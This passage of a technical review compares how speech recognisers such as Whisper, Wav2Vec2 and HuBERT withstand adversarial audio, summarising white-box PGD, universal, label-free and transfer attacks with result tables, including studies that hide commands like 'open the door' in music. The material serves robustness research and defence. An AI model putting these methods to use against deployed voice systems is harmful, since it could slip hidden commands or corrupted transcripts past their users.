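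Targeted attacks are also sensitive to small changes in how the model is run. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports that attacks weakened when the recogniser ran at a different numerical precision from the one the attacker had used, for example with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This happened on every architecture tested, both for the Carlini-Wagner attack and for a psychoacoustic attack, which hides its noise under louder parts of the speech. A success rate of 100% therefore applies only to the exact settings tested, and might be lower against a company running the same weights with different settings.

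### Noise made for one recording

Untargeted attacks allow a more direct comparison, because the experimenter can fix the noise level and measure the errors. The last column of the table above comes from an untargeted attack that uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by how much it raises the model's loss, and builds the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. At an average SNR of 20 dB, it raised WER by 7 to 13 percentage points for the three Wav2Vec2 models and by 15 to 20 points for the four supervised models.

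This result matters because misleading gradients cannot explain it. However, the genetic attack is weak. It has 2,000 rounds to search a space with at least tens of thousands of dimensions, and every model still recognised at least three-quarters of the words correctly at a noise level where gradient attacks do far more harm. The test may measure tolerance of nearly random noise more than resistance to a capable attacker.

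Training on far more audio greatly improved Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise but left it just as open to attack. In the October study, Olivier and Raj ran untargeted PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. The most useful comparison is between SpeechBrain's Transformer, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the multilingual Whisper "small", which is similar in size and accuracy but was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, some 700 times as much. Under white noise as powerful as the speech, Whisper had a WER of 52%, compared with 89% for SpeechBrain. Under adversarial noise at 35 dB, both had a WER of about 75%, and at 40 dB both were just above 60%.

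Model size made more difference. At 35 dB, the WER was 103% for the smallest multilingual model and 45% for the largest, which is still too high for usable captions.

Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise can help indirectly, through randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to every input to mask the attacker's perturbation. When Olivier and Raj tried this on Whisper "base", it cut the WER at 35 dB from 90% to 36%, but raised the WER on clean recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%.

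#### Speech Robust Bench

That study included no self-supervised model. The December 2024 version of Speech Robust Bench tested self-supervised and supervised models in the same way. For each recording, Shah and colleagues ran PGD at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, using the loss each model was trained with. They scored each model by how much its WER rose from its WER on clean speech, averaged over the four noise levels. The English recordings came from LibriSpeech's clean test set and from TEDLIUM, a collection of TED talks. The average below is the mean of the two sets where both figures exist.

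| Model | Rise on LibriSpeech (points) | Rise on TED talks (points) | Average rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 960 hours of audio | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| HuBERT Large | 50.0 | 13.9 | 32.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 60,000 hours, self-trained | 58.0 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| MMS-1B | 44.6 | 53.1 | 48.9 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 |
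| DeepSpeech2 | 62.9 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Canary-1B | 61.7 | – | 61.7 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, transducer | – | – | 69.1 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, CTC | – | – | 71.2 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec2 models are the most robust to this attack and that Canary and Parakeet are highly vulnerable. The averages support both conclusions, and all five self-supervised models in the table are more robust than every supervised one.

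On LibriSpeech alone, Whisper large-v2, Wav2Vec2 Large and MMS-1B are nearly level, and Whisper medium does better than HuBERT XL and the self-trained Wav2Vec2. Another Wav2Vec2 Large, pretrained on 63,000 hours of more varied audio, lost 61.0 points, about as many as Canary. Almost all of Wav2Vec2's lead over the larger Whisper models comes from the TED talks, where Whisper large-v2 lost more than three times as many points. Shah and colleagues note this contrast but do not explain it. It cannot be a general effect of self-supervised pretraining, since MMS-1B did worse on the talks than on the audiobooks. Canary was scored only on LibriSpeech, where nearly every model with pretraining did worse than on the talks, so comparing its score with the two-set averages exaggerates the gap.

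Model size affects the comparison in the other direction, since Whisper large-v2 has about five times as many parameters as Wav2Vec2 Large. Among models of similar size, the self-supervised ones lost fewer points even on LibriSpeech. Wav2Vec2 Base lost 53.6 points and the slightly smaller Whisper base lost 96.7, while Wav2Vec2 Large lost 44.3 and the somewhat smaller Whisper small lost 71.1.

The Wav2Vec2 Large model pretrained on only 960 hours of audio was more robust than the two versions pretrained on 60,000 hours or more, although it was the least accurate of the three on clean speech.

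Shah and colleagues also compared output methods and found CTC models more robust to attack than models with attention decoders. But most of their CTC models belong to the Wav2Vec2 family, and CTC alone does not account for the ranking. Parakeet's CTC version did slightly worse than its transducer version of the same size and had the worst average of any large model in the benchmark. DeepSpeech2, a supervised CTC model trained on the same 960 hours as Wav2Vec2 Large, lost 62.9 points on LibriSpeech, while Wav2Vec2 Large lost 44.3.

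The Spanish results were mixed. The attack raised word error rate (WER) least for a Wav2Vec2 Base, by 33.8 points, followed by MMS-1B (53.8), Whisper large-v2 (65.0), a Spanish Wav2Vec2 Large (71.0) and Canary (84.3). The Wav2Vec2 Base was the least accurate of these models on clean speech, where it got a quarter of the words wrong, but it still had the lowest WER under attack.

All these scores are averages over four noise levels, so they mix attacks that nobody would notice with plainly audible ones. At 10 dB, for example, the noise has a tenth of the speech's power and is easy to hear. A model could therefore score well overall and still be easy to fool with quiet noise.

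#### Two comparisons from 2026

Later studies still put Wav2Vec2 ahead of Whisper but disagree about the margin. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, attacked the Base versions of both models on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. They rescaled each recording to a peak amplitude of 1, limited the perturbation to at most ε in magnitude at every sample, and ran 100 steps of PGD.

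| ε | Whisper base WER | Wav2Vec2 Base WER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.0001 | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 76.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 95.5% | 34.1% |

Random noise of the same maximum size as the attack hardly affected either model. Even at ε = 0.02, WER was 6.1% for Whisper and 5.2% for Wav2Vec2, so the attack's damage came from the shape of its noise. With 1,000 recordings, the difference between the models is far too large to be chance. At ε = 0.001, the 95% confidence interval was about ±5 percentage points for Whisper and less than ±1 for Wav2Vec2.

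In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues published results for much larger models. They mainly studied what happens to private copies after fine-tuning, but they also list the errors of the public models they used to compute the perturbations, which amounts to a white-box test. They used about four hours of volunteer recordings in each of three languages, with noise at 27 dB. XLSR here is the version of Wav2Vec2 Large pretrained on 53 languages.

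| Language | Wav2Vec2 XLSR: CER (WER) | MMS-1B: CER (WER) | Whisper medium: CER (WER) | Whisper large-v3-turbo: CER (WER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 54.7% (102.0%) | 63.7% (104.7%) | 83.2% (118.1%) | 78.8% (128.0%) |
| Portuguese | 62.6% (117.2%) | 84.9% (171.0%) | 86.7% (147.9%) | 89.1% (158.6%) |
| Arabic | 67.3% (124.9%) | 66.5% (136.4%) | 85.2% (164.2%) | 79.7% (158.4%) |

On clean speech, the CERs ranged from 3% to 11%. Under attack, XLSR got more characters right than either Whisper model in all three languages. MMS-1B, trained by the same self-supervised method and about three times as large as XLSR, did worse than XLSR in Polish and Portuguese, and in Portuguese it was nearly level with Whisper medium. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computing time, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.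 The ranking makes no practical difference to a user, because a transcript with more than half its characters wrong is as useless as one with 85% wrong.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Prescott and colleagues computed a quality score of about 2.9 for their recordings at ε = 0.005, close to the 3.0 that Nafez and colleagues obtained at 27 dB, so the noise was probably about equally noticeable. Yet Wav2Vec2's WER was 17% in one study and over 100% in the other. Some of the difference must come from the test material, since XLSR already got 19% to 35% of words wrong on the clean volunteer recordings.

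The strength of the attack is probably part of the explanation too. Prescott and colleagues took steps of constant size from one random starting point. Nafez and colleagues took only 50 steps, but they used momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones, and halved the step size whenever the loss stopped rising. Speech Robust Bench also supports this explanation. It reports that PGD raised the WER of Wav2Vec2 Base on the same LibriSpeech test set by 53.6 points on average, whereas Prescott and colleagues recorded a rise of only 30 points with their loudest noise. A white-box result gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and the Wav2Vec2 figures in the table by Prescott and colleagues are likely to be well below the maximum.

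Comparisons within the self-supervised family also depend on the attack. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes a generator, a network that learns to produce harmful noise for a particular recogniser. A generator trained against HuBERT Large raised that model's WER from 2% to between 13% and 27%, depending on the settings. These error rates were roughly 70% to 80% of those a matching generator achieved against Wav2Vec2, so HuBERT was harder to attack. PGD in Speech Robust Bench gave the opposite order on LibriSpeech, where HuBERT Large lost 50.0 points and Wav2Vec2 Large lost 44.3.

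### One noise for every recording

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each recording, which takes minutes for a large model and requires the recording in advance. Shah and colleagues also tested a shared perturbation, which an attacker could compute once and add to any audio passing through a system. They optimised it on a separate set of recordings (500 for LibriSpeech) until it caused enough character errors on those, then added it to the test recordings at the same four noise levels.

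This changed the ranking. Wav2Vec2 Large, which had done best in the previous test, had the largest rise in WER of the nine leading English models, at 16.6 points. WER rose by 14.8 points for Canary, 13.9 for HuBERT XL, 8.4 and 10.9 for the two Parakeet models, and 6.2 for Whisper large-v2. It rose by only 2.7 points for Whisper base, although noise made for individual recordings had raised that model's WER by 88.5. The contrast was greater on LibriSpeech alone, where WER rose by 29.0 points for Wav2Vec2 Large and 45.8 for the version pretrained on more varied audio.

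The self-supervised models again varied in robustness. MMS-1B, with an average rise of about 3 points, was among the most robust of all the models. Whisper may have done well because a perturbation that cannot be tailored to the recording acts more like ordinary noise, which Whisper tolerates well. Shah and colleagues observe that the smaller Whisper models in particular stop perturbations from carrying over between recordings, but do not establish why.

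Whisper's resistance to shared noise may also be specific to this attack. The multilingual Whisper models detect the spoken language before transcribing in it, and Olivier and Raj found in 2022 that the detector was easy to fool. They computed a single 30-second perturbation from 70 sentences, ten in each of seven languages, to make Whisper medium classify all speech as Serbian. At nearly 40 dB, it raised the WER on new recordings by 20 to 40 points in every language. This was several times the damage that Speech Robust Bench recorded for a Whisper model of the same size, even though the benchmark's noise was louder on average.

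When Olivier and Raj made a separate perturbation for each recording, 30 steps of PGD and noise at 45 dB were enough to raise the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data. An operator can prevent this attack on language detection by setting the language in advance, and English-only recognisers are not exposed to it. A model's apparent robustness therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker has found its weakest component.

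### Why equal noise may not mean an equal test

The same algorithm at the same noise level can be a stronger attack on one model than on another. PGD raises the loss, but the experimenter counts word errors, and a large rise in loss may add few of them. If the attack lowers the probability of one correct letter to 10^−30, the loss rises by about 69, yet a CTC network may lose only that letter, while an attention decoder may lose the rest of the sentence. PGD may therefore be less efficient at causing word errors in CTC models. An attack objective closer to the number of wrong words might narrow the gap between Wav2Vec2 and Whisper.

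Poor gradients can hide a weakness altogether, as the main experiment by Prescott and colleagues shows. They filtered the recogniser's input through neural audio codecs, networks that compress a recording into discrete codes and then rebuild it. Choosing the nearest code is a discontinuous step, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. A common workaround is to compute gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With this workaround, an attack at ε = 0.005 left Whisper with a WER of about 7%, compared with 77% without a codec. When Prescott and colleagues instead used a smooth approximation of the discontinuous step during the attack, errors rose substantially, and most of the protection at intermediate compression levels disappeared. Wav2Vec2 does not present this obstacle, because its quantiser is not used in transcription, though an attack on it can still fail for other reasons.

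WER also distorts comparisons because inserted words can push it above 100%, the score of a recogniser that outputs nothing. In the Spanish part of Speech Robust Bench, Whisper base's WER rose by 159.5 points to about 174%. That is far worse than the score for an empty transcript, though neither transcript would be of any use. Nafez and colleagues found that Whisper's errors under attack were mostly insertions, while those of CTC models were mostly substitutions and deletions. The choice of measure can decide a comparison. In their Polish results, Whisper large-v3-turbo did worse than Whisper medium by WER but better by CER. CER reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because inserted characters also count as errors. Averaging WERs without a ceiling, as Speech Robust Bench does, therefore tends to make attention decoders look more fragile relative to CTC models than they are.

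The models also differ in training data. Most of the Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT models in these tests were fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, while Whisper was trained on data from the web, so a LibriSpeech test might favour the self-supervised models. Familiar material does not fully explain their good results, however, because their biggest lead in Speech Robust Bench was on TED talks, which are less like their training data.

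None of these studies attacked a Wav2Vec2 network trained from scratch on transcripts, which would have isolated the effect of pretraining. The closest substitutes, the supervised CTC Transformer of 2022 and DeepSpeech2, both did somewhat worse than Wav2Vec2 on the same audiobooks, but they also process the sound differently.

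## Attacks on the pretrained encoder without labels or a task

The attacks described so far need a finished recogniser, and most also need a transcript. An attacker who has only a public pretrained encoder can work without either by searching for faint noise that moves the encoder's representation as far as possible from that of the clean recording. The noise may cause errors in any system that uses the encoder, and the attacker does not need to know whether that system transcribes speech, identifies speakers or recognises emotions.

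### Moving the representation

Write g(x) for the representation that the encoder computes from a recording x. The attacker looks for the δ that will

maximise ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

PGD can solve this as before, with the squared distance in place of the transcription loss. The search has to start from a little random noise, because with no perturbation the distance is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero. Some versions instead minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed vectors, which is unaffected by changes in their length.

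Moving a representation further does not always cause more errors. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·z + b from a representation z. If noise moves z by r, the score changes by w·r, which is zero when r is at right angles to w. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, suggest that this may explain their results with ordinary sounds such as church bells and insects. At 20 dB, near-continuous sounds raised WER by 5.6 percentage points when they overlapped with speech, but by only 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses. The sounds in the pauses nevertheless moved the representation further. An attack that only maximises distance may use some of its permitted noise on changes that do not affect the victim's output.

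### Nine tasks on frozen encoders

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of attack on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*. They used SUPERB, a benchmark in which many tasks share one frozen encoder. Each task learns only a weight for each encoder layer and a small network that turns the weighted sum of the layers' outputs into an answer. The attacker knew the encoder but not the task, the layer weights or the small network, so Wu and colleagues averaged all the layers equally and maximised the distance between the clean and perturbed averages, using an iterative gradient method very similar to PGD.

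For each task they drew 100 recordings, repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results. They also tested each encoder's noise on the other encoder, and used Gaussian noise of equal strength as a control. The table gives every result as an error rate, so 44.3% for intent means an accuracy of 55.7%.

| Task | Wav2Vec2, own noise | Wav2Vec2, HuBERT noise | Wav2Vec2, Gaussian noise | HuBERT, own noise | HuBERT, Wav2Vec2 noise | HuBERT, Gaussian noise |
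|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (WER) | 19.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 26.8% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Phoneme recognition | 28.3% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 18.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Keyword spotting | 34.3% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 35.7% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Intent of a command | 44.3% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Details of a command (CER) | 20.2% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 36.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Speaker identification | 18.7% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 23.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
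| Speaker verification | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Who spoke when (diarisation) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 2.5% | 18.4% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Emotion recognition | 20.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |

The attack worked on all nine tasks. Noise made on the other encoder did much less damage, but always more than Gaussian noise, though sometimes only slightly (1.7% against 0.3% for intent on HuBERT). HuBERT's noise harmed Wav2Vec2 more than Wav2Vec2's noise harmed HuBERT on eight of the nine tasks. This may be partly because Wav2Vec2 tolerated noise less well in general, since Gaussian noise also caused it more errors than HuBERT on every task.

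On clean speech, both encoders had a WER of 0% and an accuracy of 100% on every task except diarisation, where the error was just over 2%. Wu and colleagues say they selected the recordings at random, but they must have drawn them from recordings that the systems already handled correctly. In a similar set-up, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*) measured an accuracy of only 67.5% on emotion recognition with a large Wav2Vec2 encoder. At that accuracy, the chance of getting 100 random recordings all right is about 10^−17. Diarisation is probably the exception because small timing errors make a perfect score rare. All the errors in the table apart from those in diarisation therefore come from the added noise, but the selection probably left out many borderline recordings, which would have been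 the easiest to attack.

Wu and colleagues give a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.7 without a unit, so the loudness of the noise is uncertain. If this is a percentage, the SNR was about 43 dB for a ratio of amplitudes or about 22 dB for a ratio of powers. In their listening test, five people each judged 36 pairs of recordings, choosing which of the two matched a reference. They were right 58.9% of the time. People who were only guessing would average 50%, and would score this high over 180 judgements only about 1% of the time, so listeners could probably hear some of the noise.

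Wu and colleagues also measured how far noise moved the Wav2Vec2 representation, relative to the representation's length. Noise made to attack Wav2Vec2 moved it by 81%, noise made to attack HuBERT by 58% and Gaussian noise by 30%. Gaussian noise moved the representation more than a third as far as the Wav2Vec2 attack did but caused only a fortieth of the word errors, so the direction of the movement must matter as well as its size.

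An attacker who also knows the task can do far more harm. Mousavi and colleagues attacked large versions of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM at 30 dB, using gradients from the finished classifiers. They counted an answer as robust only if it stayed correct under all four attacks they tried. Accuracy on keywords, intent, speaker identity and emotion fell to between 0.5% and 7.5%.

### Finished recognisers built on the same encoder

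SUPERB keeps the encoder frozen, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights. In March 2022, Olivier and Raj tested whether noise computed without labels still works after fine-tuning. They ran 500 steps of PGD on the pretrained Wav2Vec2 Base encoder, maximising the squared distance between its Transformer's outputs for clean and perturbed audio. They then tested the perturbed LibriSpeech recordings on the seven recognisers from their white-box tests.

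| Victim model | Clean WER | WER at 30 dB | WER at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| LSTM, attention decoder | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 7.9% | 23.2% |
| Transformer, attention decoder | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 6.3% | 12.9% |

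The two Base recognisers had started from the encoder that Olivier and Raj attacked, and noise in the imperceptible range disrupted both. The Large model has a similar design and learned from the same audiobooks, but it has separate weights, and the noise hardly affected it. So at 30 dB the noise exploited weaknesses of one trained encoder, not of every Wav2Vec2 model, although targeted noise made on the Large model did partly carry over to Base. The Base recogniser fine-tuned on 960 hours suffered more than the one fine-tuned on 100, which is odd because more fine-tuning would normally take the weights further from those of the attacked encoder. Olivier and Raj do not explain this.

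The supervised models did about as well as Wav2Vec2 Large or somewhat worse. These results show that noise made using Wav2Vec2 Base does not transfer to the supervised models at 30 dB, but they don't show how those models would respond to noise made using their own encoders.

### With and without the transcript

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) found that an attack that didn't use the transcript was stronger than one that did. They ran 300 steps of PGD on the Base versions of Wav2Vec2 and WavLM, using 918 LibriSpeech recordings. The first attack maximised the distance in the last layer, and the second maximised the CTC loss on the true transcript. The table gives the rise in WER in percentage points.

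| SNR | Wav2Vec2, label-free | Wav2Vec2, CTC loss | WavLM, label-free | WavLM, CTC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 90 | 23 | 83 | 46 |
| 20 dB | 51 | 5 | 47 | 20 |
| 30 dB | 10 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 40 dB | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

One possible reason is that the CTC loss can rise steeply with few extra errors, while a large distance over the whole recording requires changes at many time steps. But the CTC attack was also unusually weak. It raised Wav2Vec2's WER by an average of about 8 points over these four noise levels, compared with 54 points for PGD on Wav2Vec2 Base in Speech Robust Bench. A better-tuned CTC attack might well have beaten the label-free one.

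Mousavi and colleagues found that labels help the attacker when attacks are stronger. For a Wav2Vec2 encoder they had trained to resist attack, intent classification accuracy was 68% and 73% under two attacks that used the correct labels, and 85% under one that only moved the representation as far as possible. Label-free attacks are therefore a poor measure of the worst case, though they are convenient for an attacker who lacks information about the victim.

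### The same attack on supervised encoders

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Olivier and Raj attacked a supervised encoder's representations in this way, so their results cannot show whether self-supervised encoders' representations are unusually easy to change. Studies from 2026 have attacked supervised encoders, but none cleanly compares them with self-supervised ones.

The closest work is *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026). Its attack computes a single perturbation for each recording that lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations in several encoders at once. The targets included HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and S3Tokenizer, which was trained on transcribed speech to turn audio into discrete codes for other models. On recordings of read English, the perturbations raised HuBERT's WER from 3% to 157% and Whisper's from 2% to 111%,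 while slightly stronger Gaussian noise left both below 4%. The adversarial perturbations also raised the WER of seven recognisers not used in the attack to between 20% and 64%.

The attack depended on the timing of the noise. In a separate test, it gave HuBERT a WER of 193%, but the same noise shifted in time gave only 14%. The noise was also audible, with an SNR of 16 to 18 dB, and 20 listeners rated the sound quality at 3.0 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise level to the background in a café or street.

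These results show that label-free attacks can also break supervised models, but not which type of encoder is more fragile, because the noise was a compromise between several targets. In the last layer, the similarity between clean and attacked speech was 0.08 for HuBERT and 0.85 for Whisper. HuBERT's representations may have been easier to change, or the search may have focused on HuBERT because its gradients were larger.

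Cosine similarities are also hard to compare between encoders. If all of an encoder's vectors share a large common component, they point in nearly the same direction whatever the sound, and a similarity of 0.85 may mean a drastic change. Whisper's transcripts were useless, which suggests that its encoder's output did change drastically. Kovalev and Manocha found that last-layer distances in one large Wav2Vec2 model were about a thousand times smaller than in the other encoders they tested.

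They therefore measured each distance in units of the distance between two takes of the same actor speaking the same sentence in the same way. They then added continuous sounds to the pauses in recordings. In five HuBERT and WavLM encoders, a sound 24 to 34 dB quieter than the recording's own background noise moved the representation by one unit. In two Whisper encoders, the sound that moved it this far was only 4 to 18 dB quieter than the background noise. Whisper's representation is steadier under this kind of noise, but the white-box tests showed that tolerance of ordinary noise predicts resistance to attack poorly. They left Wav2Vec2 out of the comparison because its distances were too small to measure reliably.

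*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked encoders one at a time in three models that answer questions about videos. The encoders' similarities under their own noise were 0.50, 0.74 and 0.93, so encoders evidently differ a great deal. However, each encoder's noise was the same for all recordings, and in the first model it was louder than the original sound, so this is weak evidence about faint noise. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compute separate noise for each encoder at the same SNR and express the movement in a unit like the one Kovalev and Manocha used.

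### How the damage develops from layer to layer

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attack changed HuBERT's representations more in later layers. The similarity between the representations of clean and attacked speech fell from 0.88 at the input to the Transformer to 0.08 after its last layer. As in HuBERT, the outputs of Whisper's early layers changed relatively little.

S3Tokenizer followed the same pattern. The noise changed the waveform by 15% of its vector length, the spectrogram by 77% and the encoder's output by 152%. The output vectors had an average similarity of −0.25 to the clean ones, and 99.7% of the discrete codes changed. The largest relative increase came from computing the spectrogram, which is a fixed calculation, so what the network learned does not account for all of the amplification.

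Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues measured something different, the local intrinsic dimensionality of each layer. This describes how quickly the number of neighbouring vectors grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. The estimate for one vector is

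LID = −[ (1/(k−1)) Σ (i from 1 to k−1) log(r_i / r_k) ]^−1

where r_i is the distance to its i-th nearest neighbour and k is the number of neighbours considered. A higher value means that the vectors around a point spread out in more directions.

In clean speech, the dimension generally fell from the early layers to the late ones. Attacks raised it, and the label-free attack raised it most. Loud ordinary noise also raised it. At 20 dB, a competing speaker increased Wav2Vec2's overall dimension by 2.7, as much as the label-free attack did. At 30 to 40 dB, the profile under ordinary noise was close to that of clean speech, while the attacks still raised the dimension in the early layers.

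This does not contradict the growing damage in HuBERT, because similarity measures how far a vector has moved from its clean position, while dimension describes how the attacked vectors are arranged relative to one another. A faint change in an early layer can be detectable before later layers turn it into a large displacement. For WavLM at 30 dB, a simple classifier could use the dimensions of the 12 layers to separate the label-free attack from ordinary noise almost perfectly. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues did not test an attacker trying to avoid detection or study any supervised encoder.

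An intervention by Mousavi and colleagues provides evidence that movement inside the encoder causes the errors. They trained their three encoders on 100 hours of unlabelled speech to keep every layer steady under attack. This cut the movement of the combined representation by more than 80% and raised accuracy under attack by 46 points on average, but lowered accuracy on clean speech by 2 points. Steadying only the last layer raised accuracy under attack by about 25 points, and in the Wav2Vec2 model they examined, it left most earlier layers less stable than the other methods did.

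The training also had to keep the clean representations close to the original ones. Without that condition, movement in Wav2Vec2's representations fell by 93%, but accuracy under attack rose by only 13.5 points and clean accuracy dropped by 21 points. This is because an encoder can also become steady by discarding information about the speech.

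## Attacks that transfer between separately trained models

An attacker who has neither the victim model's weights nor the public encoder it was built on has to compute the noise on a different model. Early experiments found that this failed on speech recognisers, at least when the attacker wanted the victim to output a particular sentence. In 2022, such attacks began to work between self-supervised models with different weights, sizes and pretraining objectives. The same noise put almost none of the attacker's words into supervised models' transcripts, though it still ruined most of them.

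### Early failures on DeepSpeech

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, tested transfer under conditions that gave the attacker nearly every advantage. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, the CTC recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked, using the same architecture, settings and LibriSpeech recordings. The copies, which later papers call DeepSpeech2 models, differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. The researchers chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on one copy to make it output one of eleven false sentences, such as "open the door". They then tested the perturbed recordings on the other copies.

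None of the 17,243 perturbed recordings made another copy output the chosen sentence, and the sentence never appeared among that copy's ten most likely transcripts. Training the copies with the same random seed did not help, because graphics processors introduce small random differences during training, so the copies still end up with different weights. Abdullah and colleagues also used PGD to make about 240,000 recordings on which the attacked copy was more than 90% confident of the false sentence, and none of those transferred either.

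These counts overstate the evidence because many of the recordings are successive versions of the same attack. The Carlini-Wagner test had 98 × 11 = 1,078 distinct pairs of recording and target. Zero successes across those pairs still suggests a true success rate below roughly 0.3%.

Attacks could transfer when the target was very close to the correct transcript. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", such a target might be the model's second choice, "Mary belittled a lamb". When Abdullah and colleagues targeted the attacked copy's second choice, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For its third choice, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. They counted only exact matches with the target, so the experiment does not show how many ordinary errors the noise caused in the other copies.

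In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suspected that these failures occurred because the attack overfitted its perturbations to one model. They started from the same Carlini-Wagner method but optimised the perturbation to survive simulated playback through a loudspeaker, and hid the commands in a two-second clip of a song. Five of the ten commands tested transferred to at least one other system. For those five, they had 439 clips that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Of these, 163 (37%) also worked on version 0.2.0 and 325 (74%) on Microsoft's commercial speech service.

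The results varied greatly between commands. "Where is my car" worked on version 0.2.0 in 140 of 141 clips. "Turn off the light" never worked on that version, but it worked on Microsoft's service in 87 of 92 clips. All the clips for one command came from a single optimisation run on one piece of music, so they are far from independent.

The test was also much easier than the earlier one. The noise was about 4 to 12 dB quieter than the music, and an attack counted as successful if the command appeared anywhere in the top ten transcripts for DeepSpeech or the top five for Microsoft. At that loudness, the perturbation may contain recognisable traces of the spoken command, which any good recogniser could detect. Chen and colleagues suggest that commands transfer better when their sounds are spaced as in natural speech. Their experiment shows that targeted transfer is possible with loud noise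 but does not contradict the finding that quiet noise fails.

### Noise made on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT

In September 2022, Olivier and colleagues attacked self-supervised models with quiet noise. They gave each of 85 LibriSpeech recordings, three to seven seconds long, a false target sentence of similar length, such as "He had hardly the strength to stammer". The attack minimised the sum of the targeted losses from two proxy models, Wav2Vec2 Large and HuBERT Large, both trained on 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks and 960 hours of transcribed ones.

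They changed the Carlini-Wagner attack to try to prevent overfitting. They ran 10,000 steps with the noise limit fixed at a level that gave an average SNR of 30 dB, instead of gradually tightening it. To choose a stopping point, they kept the perturbation with the lowest targeted loss on a third model, data2vec Base, which was not used to compute the gradients.

They then gave the same 85 perturbed recordings to 12 other public models and scored each output against the attacker's sentence t:

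targeted score = max(1 − WER(f(x + δ), t), 0)

This score gives partial credit, so it can differ from the share of attacks that succeeded perfectly. If the target is "he had hardly the strength to stammer" and the model outputs "he had hardly the strain to stammer now", one substitution and one insertion in seven words give a WER of 29% and a score of 71%. An average score of 50% could mean that half the transcripts were perfect, or that every transcript was half right.

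The last column of the table gives the WER against the true transcript, capped at 100%.

| Victim model | Pretraining audio | Clean WER | Targeted score, 30 dB | Targeted score, 22 dB | WER against true text, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 1.8% | 80.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| data2vec Large | 960 hours of audiobooks | 1.9% | 66.0% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | 960 hours of audiobooks | 2.6% | 55.7% | 62.9% | 100% |
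| Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | 960 hours of audiobooks | 3.4% | 53.9% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 960 hours of audiobooks | 2.3% | 50.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 960 hours of audiobooks | 3.5% | 50.4% | 62.4% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Mixed English audio | 2.9% | 21.7% | 22.9% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, Common Voice | Volunteer recordings | 7.7% | 19.7% | 36.1% | 100% |
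| M-CTC Large | None | 21.7% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 3.5% | 7.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
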